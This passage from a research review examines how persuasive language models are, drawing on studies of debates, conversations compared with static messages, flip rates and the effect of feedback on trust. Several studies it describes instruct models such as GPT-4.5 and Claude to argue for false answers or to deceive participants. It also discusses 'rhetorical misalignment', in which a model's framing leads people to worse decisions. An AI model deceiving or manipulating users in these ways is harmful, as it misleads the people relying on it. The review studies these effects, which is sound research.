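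Students switched diets after 4 of 134 conversations with an agent (3%), compared with 39 of 295 with another student (13%). Each conversation between students counts twice because either student could switch. After adjusting for differences between players and games, Flamino and colleagues estimated that the odds of a switch were about six times lower with an agent. Because students switched only four times after talking to an agent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 times lower. In the mixed games, students named agents as the least convincing player 31 times and other students 11 times.

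The agents changed their minds after 43 of the same 134 conversations, so the students did far more of the persuading. How readily models give way when people object is a separate question, and the researchers influenced it here by programming some agents to be stubborn and others to be suggestible.

The models' age is the obvious explanation for the difference from later studies, but the agents also had handicaps that had little to do with the quality of their arguments. Some stopped abruptly when they reached their message limit. Others greeted the same person several times or replied to themselves. In the mixed games, 14 students accused a player of being a bot. Flamino and colleagues also used Llama 2, a weaker model than GPT-4, because conversations between agents broke down when they all used the same model.

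They also used a stricter definition of a change of mind, so someone who had become less sure about being vegan but still preferred it would count as unmoved. That makes the 3% hard to compare with a shift measured in points, but it cannot explain why students were more persuasive than agents in the same game. The result is good evidence about those agents but only weakly indicates what a current model could do.

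### Debaters and listeners

Unlike these experiments, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports results for both people who argued with a model and people who only followed the argument. About 7% of debaters said they had changed their position, compared with about 34% of listeners who knew that AI was involved and 62% of listeners who did not know.

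The debaters were volunteers with no professional debating experience. They chose their own topics, preferably ones they had strong opinions about. These ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether cannabis should be legal in the UK. They knew their opponent was a language model and that it might sound very persuasive. Ten debates were against ChatGPT. The other 28 were against GPT-4 Turbo with a set of debating rules. It had to identify the person's view, take the opposite one, and choose a move such as asking a question, challenging a claim or pointing out a contradiction. It also had to concede if it ran out of arguments.

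De Wynter and Yuan then turned the transcripts into audio, using two similar male voices so that typing quality would not affect anyone's judgment. Fifteen people listened, in three groups of five. One group knew nothing about AI, another knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and the third knew the identity of each speaker.

Both sets of percentages come from very few people. The 7% is an unweighted average of 11% for the rule-guided system and 3% for ChatGPT, although the rule-guided system had nearly three times as many debates. Weighting by the number of debates gives about 9%. The 3% is also puzzling, because no whole number of people out of ten equals 3%. If three of the 38 debaters changed their position, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

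The listeners heard 51 debates, including 13 between two models. Five listeners answering once per debate would give 255 answers, and the published figures of 62.0%, 34.1% and 34.9% match 158, 87 and 89 answers out of 255. The 62% therefore appears to be the share of answers from five people that reported a change of mind. The unaware group reported about 70 more changes than either of the other groups, but two listeners who changed their minds unusually often could have produced that difference by themselves.

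Even with larger groups, the 62% would be the wrong figure to set against the debaters' 7%. The debaters knew they were facing a model, so the listeners who also knew about the AI are a closer match. That leaves 34% against 7%, and several other differences could explain the rest of the gap:

- The debaters had picked subjects they cared about. The listeners had to take whatever came, including subjects they had hardly thought about. One changed their mind after learning that germs could reach their toothbrush.
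- The survey asked debaters whether their position had changed, hardened or stayed the same. Listeners could say that theirs had changed "completely" or "slightly", so a small doubt was enough to count. They also rated their agreement with each topic before and after the debate, and in the two groups that knew about the AI those ratings barely moved.
- A listener could be won over by either speaker. A debater faced only the model's case against their own view.
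- The debaters read and typed, while the listeners heard a finished performance. Some debaters complained that the model replied too fast and that it was hard to keep up, a problem that the audio would have removed.

The result also depends on whether we count concessions or changes of opinion. The person conceded in 11 of the 38 debates (29%), so by that measure the debaters gave way about as often as the listeners who knew about the AI. But far fewer people reported changing their opinion, so most of those who conceded must have kept theirs. They may simply have run out of replies or patience. Some debaters said the exchange made them examine why they held their view, and three became more confident when the model failed to beat them. Others felt bullied, and one wrote, "it makes me think I have to be wrong".

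Listeners also distinguished winning from persuading. Some slightly agreed with the AI but named the other speaker the winner, while others chose whoever shared their opinion. De Wynter and Yuan report that knowing one speaker was an AI made listeners more critical of its arguments. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, however, people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who believed they were debating a human. That may be because losing to a machine is less embarrassing, or because people took a well-written argument as a sign of AI. Neither experiment gives firm reason to expect that labelling a model as AI will protect people from being persuaded by it.

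The debaters' 7% shows that people can argue with a capable model about something they care about, and even concede, without changing their opinion. Arguing may not be what kept their opinions in place, though, because the same people might have been just as hard to move if they had only listened. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people drifted towards the side they had been assigned, which suggests that making a case strengthens attachment to it. People in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also exchanged messages with the model, but they had no side to defend and nothing to win, and their opinions moved a long way. Having a case to argue may therefore matter more than having a chance to reply, though the two experiments also used different models and messages of very different lengths. A fair test would compare the debaters with people who held the same opinions beforehand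 but were randomly assigned to each read one debater's exchange instead.

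## Taking part in a conversation compared with reading the argument

People who argue with a model also read what it writes, so reading alone may explain some changes of mind. To find out what the exchange adds, researchers can have some people talk to the model and others read a static message, a fixed persuasive text they cannot answer. Three experiments made this comparison on political questions. One found that conversation moved opinions about 50% more than the message did, and the other two found no difference.

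### Why an exchange could persuade more or less

Psychologists usually start from the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking hard about what a message claims. People who elaborate check the reasons against what they already know and come up with questions and objections, while others rely on cues such as how expert the source sounds. The theory predicts that opinions change more, and stay changed for longer, when people have thought hard about the arguments (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). A conversation should encourage that effort, because it is difficult to reply to an argument after only skimming it.

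The same effort could also make people harder to persuade. People are especially likely to counterargue, or come up with objections to a persuasive message, when it threatens an opinion they hold strongly. Readers can do this in their heads, but participants in a conversation can also put their objections to the model and see how well it answers.

Suppose someone opposes a tax on fatty food because it would fall hardest on poor families. A leaflet that never mentions poor families does not answer that objection. A model can reply that the government could spend the money from the tax on school meals. If the person finds this convincing, they drop an objection they would have kept after reading the leaflet. If they notice that nobody has promised to spend the money that way, they have one more reason to oppose the tax. So being able to object protects people only if they can tell a good answer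 from one that merely sounds good.

### Experiments that compare talking with reading

The experiment that favours conversation is also by far the largest. Hackenburg and colleagues had some people in the United Kingdom read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, while others discussed a political issue with the same model for between two and ten turns. The message shifted opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and conversation shifted them by 2.9 points more. In a later experiment with GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. The paper reports gains of 41% and 52%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1, so conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message with both models. Everyone had written down the reasons for their opinion beforehand, but the people who read the message got no reply to those reasons.

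When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after the GPT-4o experiment, the conversation's advantage over the message had shrunk. The effect of the conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size, and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0, or about half. The decline in the conversation's lead was statistically significant, although so few people returned that the conversation could still have been nearly two points ahead or behind. This decline is the opposite of what the theory predicts if conversation makes people think harder.

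Argyle and colleagues set out to test that theory directly. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one with 1,819 people on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background, including their age, religion, income and politics
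- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model offered no new arguments and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The two messages and the direct conversation shifted opinions by similar amounts, while the motivational interview was often the least effective and had no detectable effect on opinions about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had expected the interview to do best and the generic message to do worst. Where the treatments worked, they shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

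In the experiment on teachers, though, talking to the model made people more willing to see their political opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, which reading the messages did not. Argyle and colleagues suspect this happened because the model often argued for tolerance in those conversations. They found no such effect in the experiment on immigration.

In the third, much smaller experiment, Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, in Hebrew. A quarter of them discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and a quarter read a paragraph by the model on each question. The rest either discussed the questions with a person or read paragraphs written by a person. Everyone knew whether they were dealing with a person or a bot. People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting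 with the bot and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With humans, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%.

These percentages are not persuasion rates, because they count changes both toward and away from the bot's view. Havin and Kleinman gave the bot its opinions at random, so it sometimes agreed with the person from the start. Each question had only two possible answers, so a person who agreed with the bot and then changed their answer moved away from its view. The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without a chat or text in between, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with either. People changed their answers more often after disagreeing with their partner, which suggests that at least some of the changes came from the arguments.

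Conversation may have affected confidence instead. People became significantly more confident after chatting with the bot but not after reading its paragraphs. However, a direct comparison gave no good evidence that the two increases differed, so any effect of conversation on confidence is uncertain.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues | Havin and Kleinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One 200-word message | One message, generic or tailored | One paragraph on each of five questions |
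| Conversation | 2 to 10 turns, about 9 minutes on average | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | Open-ended chat about all five questions |
| Effect of the text | 6.1 and 6.9 points | About 2.5 to 4 points | 18.4% of answers changed |
| Added by conversation | 2.9 and 3.6 points | Nothing detectable | 0.8 percentage points, not significant |

### Why similar designs give different answers

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the smaller experiments could have missed a gain of the same proportion. If conversation had been 50% more persuasive than the message in Argyle and colleagues' experiment, it would have added between 1.3 and 2 points. With about 310 people in each group, they could reliably detect differences of roughly 1.5 points or more. Their results rule out a gain of three points but not one of 1.3. In Havin and Kleinman's experiment, the same proportional gain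 would have changed another 9% of answers. Their margin of error was somewhere between 7 and 15 percentage points, depending on how often the same people changed several answers. They also report a Bayes factor of 13.4 comparing the two bot conditions, which they take as strong evidence of no difference. But they label it the way researchers normally label evidence for a difference, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

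The most obvious difference between the experiments is time. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, whereas the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants in those conversations could stop after two turns but averaged seven. The American conversations ended after six turns and lasted a few minutes at most. The British comparison therefore combines the effect of replying with the effect of spending several times as long on the subject, though the message was far more effective per minute.

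A longer conversation can also include more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model different persuasive strategies and found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The average conversation across their experiments contained 5.6 such claims. Even if the message had contained no facts, 5.6 claims at 0.3 points each would explain only 1.7 of the 2.9 points that conversation added. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, and claims may matter more in some conversations than in others. But it suggests that facts account for some of the gain and probably not all of it.

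Argyle and colleagues had more control over content. They asked GPT-4o to summarise the main argument each person had received, and the summaries were much the same whether the person had read a message or had a conversation. When the argument stayed the same, the chance to answer it made no detectable difference. But a one-sentence summary can't show whether the conversations contained more supporting evidence.

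Tailoring seems to matter less than people often assume. In the American experiments, the model had information about the person's background in the conversations but not when it wrote the generic message. The tailored message is therefore a fairer comparison, and conversation did no better than that either. In the British experiments, giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average. In some versions, this included both the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, so having someone's reasons for disagreeing can apparently help a model very little. This doesn't settle how much it helps to answer objections as they come up, since people may think of new ones or care more about an answer they asked for.

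The model's strategy in the conversation also matters. In the British experiments, one strategy, deep canvassing, had the model draw out people's views before arguing. It was less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Giving people facts and evidence worked best, beating that basic instruction by 2.3 points, almost as much as conversation added to the GPT-4o message. The motivational interview also did poorly, so it is unlikely that people change their minds just by explaining their views, and the model seems to need to supply arguments.

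The topics also differed. Argyle and colleagues chose immigration and schools because Americans are sharply divided over them, while the first British experiment used issues with moderate public support. This difference might explain why opinions moved less in the United States. The American model also always opposed the person's view, but that probably doesn't explain the smaller effect. In the British experiments, people who disagreed at first moved by 15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 points for everyone, perhaps because they had further to go.

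The gain from conversation may also be larger with newer models. GPT-4 was the oldest model in these comparisons, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that improvements in models could help conversation more than static messages. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the size of the gain today is uncertain. The British result most likely arose because conversation held people's attention for longer and exposed them to more arguments. That would be consistent with an advantage that appears in long conversations and is gone a month later. If so, a long enough text might do as well, but a 200-word message is too short to test this.

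### What the meta-analysis compares

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Whether the persuasion took place in a conversation or through a single message also had no significant effect (p = 0.525).

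Each of the 12 results in that test is the gap between a model and a human who persuaded in the same format. The test therefore measures whether models do better relative to humans in conversation than in text, not whether conversation is more persuasive than text. If a message moved opinions by three points and a conversation moved them by six, regardless of whether the persuader was a model or a human, conversation would be twice as persuasive. But the gap between model and human would be zero in both formats, and the meta-analysis would find no effect.

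Havin and Kleinman's results point in opposite directions on the two questions. The bot changed slightly more answers by chatting than by text, but it trailed humans by 4.4 percentage points in the chats and by only 2.8 in the texts. In a meta-analysis of this kind, the result would therefore count against conversation. None of these differences was significant.

Hölbling and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for the model, the format and the subject together. Models did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and the difference was highly statistically significant. However, the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and they warn that it may fit the data too closely to be trusted. Also, every study of health and every study of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, while every study of Claude used conversations. With so little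 overlap, the analysis can hardly separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the model or the subject.

### Reading a model's argument when the answer is known

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for the effect of reading a model's argument on questions that have correct answers. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience were given multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. They answered a question, read an analysis that a model had written in advance, and answered again. They could not reply to the model.

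The researchers told the models to assist physicians and recommend the best decision, so any wrong answers were the models' own mistakes. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 answers.

Cheng and colleagues report corrections and new errors as shares of all answers, so these figures need converting to be comparable with flip rates. They don't give each model's starting accuracy, but they assigned questions at random, so it is reasonable to assume that about 45.7% of answers were right beforehand for each model. The table applies that assumption to five of the eight models.

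| Model | Wrong to right, share of all answers | Right to wrong, share of all answers | Approximate g | Approximate h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% | 47% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 1.2% | 37% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% | 41% | 8% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 15.1% | 6.6% | 28% | 14% |

The harmful flip rates for individual models are based on very few flipped answers. GPT-5.1's 2.4% is consistent with two answers out of 82, and the small Tülu model's 6.6% with ten out of 152. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is plausible, since the Tülu model itself got only half the questions right, but the counts are too small to rank the stronger models reliably.

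Across all eight models, participants who read the analyses abandoned about 6% or 7% of their correct answers (h) and corrected between 27% and 30% of their wrong ones (g). At those rates, reading the analyses would help a group that began below roughly 80% accuracy and hurt one that began above it. Experts would probably abandon fewer correct answers than these participants did, so the 80% threshold is not a rule for physicians.

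The rates also depended on whether the model was right. When it was, people corrected 36.4% of their wrong answers and abandoned 5.6% of their right ones. When it was wrong, they corrected 17.4% and abandoned 10.3%. After reading an analysis that reached the wrong answer, 32 people moved to the right answer and about 15 moved away from it. This may be because an analysis can contain useful facts even if its conclusion is wrong. But people may also have done better because they had a second look at the question, and Cheng and colleagues had no group who answered twice without reading an analysis.

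In the quiz, Claude talked people out of at least 21.5% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, but conversation can't be assumed to explain the difference from the 10.3%, because too much else differed. Claude had instructions to deceive and sounded certain, and the quiz takers had no special training in most of the subjects. The medical participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which gave them a chance to learn how far to trust the models. The number of options matters too, because someone who gives up a wrong answer on a two-option question must switch to the right one, but on a five-option question they can switch to another wrong answer.

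Cheng and colleagues focus mainly on what they call rhetorical misalignment, in which the way a model presents information leads people to a worse decision than the information itself would justify. One question involved a patient with a build-up of earwax who could hear well. A participant chose correctly because the patient had no other health problems, but switched to a wrong answer after reading in the model's analysis that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Treating the AI as an authority was the most common pattern in the explanations that the researchers classified, at 58.9%.

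The experiment with people can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts, because each model chose both. To hold the facts constant, the researchers had another model play two kinds of decision-maker, one that reasoned carefully and one with common human biases. When both read the same facts in a small Llama model's words, the careful one was correct about six percentage points more often. When they read them in GPT-5.1's words, the gap was less than one point. This suggests that wording can matter, but the biased decision-maker was a model told to be biased, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much wording affects people.

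In a conversation, the participant who switched answers over the earwax could have pointed out again that the patient heard well. The model might then have withdrawn the suggestion, which could have led the participant back to the right answer. Or it might have explained at length why patients often fail to notice gradual hearing loss, which could have made the participant more confident in the wrong one.

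### Yoked readers

Researchers could isolate the effect of taking part by pairing each participant with a yoked reader, who reads exactly the conversation that the participant had. Both would answer the question before and after the conversation. If the researchers decide at random who argues and who reads, and match each pair on their first answer and their confidence in it, the two differ mainly in whether they could contribute.

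Having people read a transcript of a participant's conversation would remove several of the problems with the experiments above. The reader and the participant would see the same facts in the same order. They would also spend the same amount of time if the messages appeared on the reader's screen at the pace of the original conversation. De Wynter and Yuan came close to this design by having people listen to others' debates with a model, but only the debaters had chosen their topics.

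Even a careful comparison of people who argue with a model and people who read the conversation would leave some other differences between them. The model replies to the participant's objections, which may not be the ones the reader would have raised. If participants changed their minds more often than readers, the reason could be either that they took part or that the arguments suited them better. Researchers could check this by asking everyone beforehand for the main reason for their view, then separately analyzing participant-reader pairs who gave the same one. The reader also sees how the participant reacted, and may follow the example of someone who writes "fair enough, you're right", so it would help to have a second group of readers who see only the model's messages.

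Studies making this comparison should use the two flip rates as their outcome measures, with g for changes of mind for the better and h for changes for the worse. Suppose that taking part made both kinds of change 1.5 times as likely. The change in accuracy would also be multiplied by 1.5, so a gain of 10 points from reading would become a gain of 15, and a loss of 10 would become a loss of 15. Taking part would increase both the benefit of a good adviser and the harm from a bad one, without making people better at telling them apart. To make people better at that, it would have to raise g by a larger factor than h, or lower h without lowering g as much.

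Such an experiment would need about 290 people in each role who started with the right answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a harmful flip rate of 30% among readers and 20% among participants. If 70% of people start out right, researchers would have to recruit about 415 for each role, eight times as many as Havin and Kleinman had in each of their groups. Measuring the helpful flip rate equally well would take more recruits, because fewer people start out wrong. The questions would need to be hard enough that some people get them wrong, but familiar enough that the others can give and defend a reason for their answer.

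## What makes people resist: arguing back, confidence and feedback

Being able to reply to a model can make people harder to persuade only if they do reply, and people seem to argue less when they think the other side is a machine.

### Arguing less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some participants were told that they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others that they were talking to another participant. In both groups, the same language model wrote all of the partner's replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the person's initial view. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from what people believed about their partner.

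People who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

Tomaino's explanation is that people like changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. People who didn't argue missed the chance to come up with reasons for their own view, which would have strengthened it.

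Tomaino reports three variations on the experiment that support this explanation. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, they argued with it more and its advantage over a human shrank. The same happened when the researchers asked people to try to persuade their partner. When people received a message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage.

The last variation may help explain two findings that seemed to conflict. Knowing that one speaker was an AI made De Wynter and Yuan's listeners more critical, while Salvi and colleagues' debaters moved further towards their opponent's side if they thought the opponent was an AI. The listeners couldn't reply, so they couldn't argue less with an AI than with a person. But this explanation doesn't fully fit the debaters, because they had a side to defend, and a goal like that should have made them argue with an AI as much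 as with a person.

People are also often wrong to believe that an AI can't be persuaded. In the diet games run by Flamino and colleagues, the agents changed position far more often than the students they talked to did.

Other researchers found that it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which talking to a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other inaccurate claims in both cases. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots work despite being seen as AI.

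The topic may explain the difference. Anyone can think of a reason to exercise in the morning, so people who choose to argue have plenty to write. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory faces detailed evidence against it from the model, and may have no good answer, whoever they think is writing. If arguing back achieves less on such topics, a label that discourages people from arguing would matter less. This is only a guess, and a test with 1,000 people could also miss a small effect of the label.

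There is no correct answer about when to exercise, so Tomaino's experiments can't show whether arguing less made anyone's judgment worse. Arguing back strengthens the view a person already has, which may be wrong, so arguing back could lower the helpful flip rate as well as the harmful one.

### Five conversations with an advisor

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people complied less with Claude's false arguments from one question to the next, which suggests that they can learn to distrust a persuader. Jones and colleagues tested what people need in order to learn this. In four experiments, people first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car when the car accelerates (forwards). The students in the first two experiments got about half the questions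 right.

Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the person in two of these and disagreed in the other two.

Jones and colleagues used the fifth and last conversation, in which the advisor always disagreed, to see how much people still trusted the advisor after the earlier conversations. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others did not.

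The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fourth recruited adults online, and the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The instructions warned people that the advisor might not always be correct, but didn't mention that it had an assigned answer to defend.

The table shows how often people ended the fifth conversation with the advisor's answer. Its columns give the advisor's record in the first four.

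| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: Hint only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: Hint only | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

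The percentages from the third experiment are all harmful flip rates, because the advisor always argued for the wrong answer to a question the person had answered correctly. This was always the last question, chosen as the correct answer the person was most confident in (95% on average). In the other experiments, about half the people started with a wrong answer, so those percentages include both harmful and helpful flips.

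The first experiment also produced very high harmful flip rates. When an advisor with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer, 96% of the people who had been right switched. But that experiment used the questions people were least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance. The same estimate for the third experiment is about 3%, so the advisor probably caused nearly all the switching there.

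### What feedback does

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference. When people were almost certain of an answer, they gave it up 38% of the time if the advisor had been right in all four earlier conversations and 48% of the time if it had been wrong in all four, a gap small enough to be chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%.

Feedback let people tell a good advisor from a bad one, but it did not make them more resistant overall. Averaged across the two kinds of advisor, the harmful flip rate was 44% with feedback and 43% without. Feedback cut the rate from 48% to 21% when the advisor had always been wrong, and raised it from 38% to 67% when the advisor had always been right. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison for the always-right advisor, but with about 50 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

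This is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's general conclusions, that trust in models starts high and falls rather than grows. The fourth experiment fits that conclusion better. People accepted the model's answer in 83% of their first disagreements with it, which left little room for trust to grow.

It was reasonable for people to trust an advisor with a perfect record. Feedback had shown them twice that the advisor was right and they were wrong about something they felt sure of. The questions were also tricky, and across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

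A rough calculation shows that a trusted advisor could still be useful even if people accepted many of its false corrections. By the fourth conversation of the third experiment, people with feedback accepted the always-right advisor's answer in 90% of disagreements. If they accepted 90% of an advisor's true corrections and 67% of its false ones, listening to it would raise their accuracy as long as it was right in more than 43% of disagreements (67/157). The harm comes when the advisor is wrong on a particular question, because people can't tell that from its record.

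Outside an experiment, people often don't get this kind of feedback. Someone who takes financial or dietary advice may wait years for a result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it. Many people also consult a model because they don't know the answer and can't check it.

People noticed some of the errors even without feedback. In the second experiment, they rated how often the advisor had been wrong on a seven-point scale. Their rating was 3.0 when it had always been right and 4.0 when it had always been wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted far fewer of the advisor's false arguments than its true ones, yet they were no warier of it in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

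Even with feedback, people distrusted the bad advisor more in their ratings than in their behaviour. In the first experiment, they gave the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life, but 61% had followed it in the conversation they had just finished. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The advisor was GPT-4.5, with instructions to argue for the wrong answer and permission to lie.

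The students had no money at stake, unlike Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average. People might resist more when a mistake has consequences for them. But most everyday exchanges with a chatbot are also short, and people get no reward for being right.

### Conversations compared with hints

Some people in the third experiment saw a one-line hint from the advisor instead of having a conversation. The advisor named one answer as correct but gave no reasons. The harmful flip rate was 17% for hints, compared with 42% for conversations.

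The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking part in a conversation, because people in the conversations also got arguments. But the hints help explain the effect of feedback. With feedback, people followed hints from an always-right advisor 25% of the time and from an always-wrong one 6% of the time. Any widening of that gap in the conversations could have been due to chance. People could therefore have been learning how reliable the advisor's answers were, without forming a bond with it through conversation.

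Hints and conversations differed more clearly in how well they separated true answers from false ones. Among people without feedback, the first four exchanges give both flip rates, because the advisor sometimes disagreed with people who were right and sometimes with people who were wrong:

| | Helpful flip rate (g) | Harmful flip rate (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

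Conversation more than tripled the helpful flip rate, g, and raised the harmful flip rate, h, by half. People who talked to the advisor became better judges than people who saw only its answer, by the standard that g should rise by a larger factor than h. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a conversation can expose a bad argument.

It isn't conclusive, though. Jones and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and in the first conversation the two rates were almost the same (65% and 59%). They also assigned each person an advisor that was either always right or always wrong in these exchanges, so the advisor's record could have affected the comparison. The benefit may also have come from seeing reasons, which a good written explanation could provide too.

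### Confidence protects correct answers

To test more carefully whether true answers are more persuasive than false ones, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, using only those where the advisor's past record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. These were people's first conversations, before the advisor had any record, and the fifth conversations in every experiment except the third. The next table covers only cases where the person disagreed with the advisor at first, so success with a true answer is a helpful flip and success with a false one is a harmful flip.

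| Advisor | Conversations | Person's average confidence beforehand | True answers accepted (g) | False answers accepted (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | First | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Model | Fifth | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Model | Both | 65% | 81% | 71% |
| Person | First | 86% | 51% | 43% |
| Person | Fifth | 89% | 65% | 33% |
| Person | Both | 88% | 59% | 34% |

In the first conversations with language models, when people were confident, those who were wrong gave up their answers clearly more often than those who were right. In the fifth, when many people were not confident, there was almost no difference. A statistical model fitted to the same data shows a similar pattern. At 50% confidence, people who were right gave up their answer about 82% of the time, and people who were wrong about 83%. At 90% confidence, the figures were 60% and 77%.

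Confidence therefore protected correct answers much more than wrong ones. People who are sure of a correct answer often know something that conflicts with a false argument, while those who are sure of a wrong one may have no reply to a good explanation. But even at 90% confidence, people gave up more than half of their correct answers during the conversation.

The model's behaviour also contributed to the truth's advantage. GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted that the person was right, despite its instructions. Across the four experiments, models conceded in 11% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood against someone who disagreed at first, but in only one of the 1,467 conversations where they defended the truth. In disagreements, the model's success rate was 8% after a concession and 71% otherwise.

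Almost half of these concessions came from one puzzle. A sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. GPT-4.5 had to argue that it was half full on day 5, and conceded in 54% of those conversations, probably because the claim is hard to defend without contradicting oneself.

Leaving out conversations with a concession narrows the gap between true and false arguments from ten points to eight, which is just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never conceded in the 702 conversations of the fourth experiment, partly because Jones and colleagues had removed the questions that caused the most concessions, including the sourdough puzzle. But GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments on the remaining questions, so GPT-5 was probably also better at following its instructions. People arguing with a model that follows its instructions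 better may lose one of the clearest signs that it is wrong.

### Human advisors

In the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of conversations and with a human advisor in 65%. These figures measure compliance, not flip rates, because they cover all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the person from the start.

For flip rates we need the fifth conversation. GPT-5 talked people out of 63% of their correct answers, and human advisors out of 33%. GPT-5 corrected 78% of the wrong answers and humans 65%. Because half the answers were right beforehand, the formula for accuracy after an exchange gives:

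- **GPT-5:** 0.5 × (1 − 0.63) + 0.5 × 0.78 = 57.5%
- **Human advisors:** 0.5 × (1 − 0.33) + 0.5 × 0.65 = 66%

People improved more with human persuaders than with GPT-5, although the humans were less persuasive. GPT-5 corrected somewhat more wrong answers, but it also talked people out of nearly twice as many correct ones. The evidence for this difference is weak, since the gap between the effects of true and false arguments was not significantly larger for humans than for GPT-5. The result also depends on the advisor being wrong half the time, as it was in this study. If an advisor were nearly always right, being more persuasive would make it more helpful.

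The human advisors were ordinary participants who had answered the same questions and then had to defend an assigned answer. Their success rate was lowest, at 26%, for false answers they had rejected, and highest, at 74%, for true answers to questions they had got wrong. Disbelieving a claim therefore didn't by itself make them less persuasive. People may find it hard to argue for an answer when they know why it is wrong, which would give their listeners some protection that a model may not offer.

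A good record helped human advisors much less than it helped GPT-5, possibly because their explanations were less accurate. Even when they had to argue for the truth, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 4.8% of GPT-5's. One advisor correctly argued that the balloon moves forwards but explained that the helium "makes it defy gravity". People who heard explanations like that may have thought the advisor's past success was luck.

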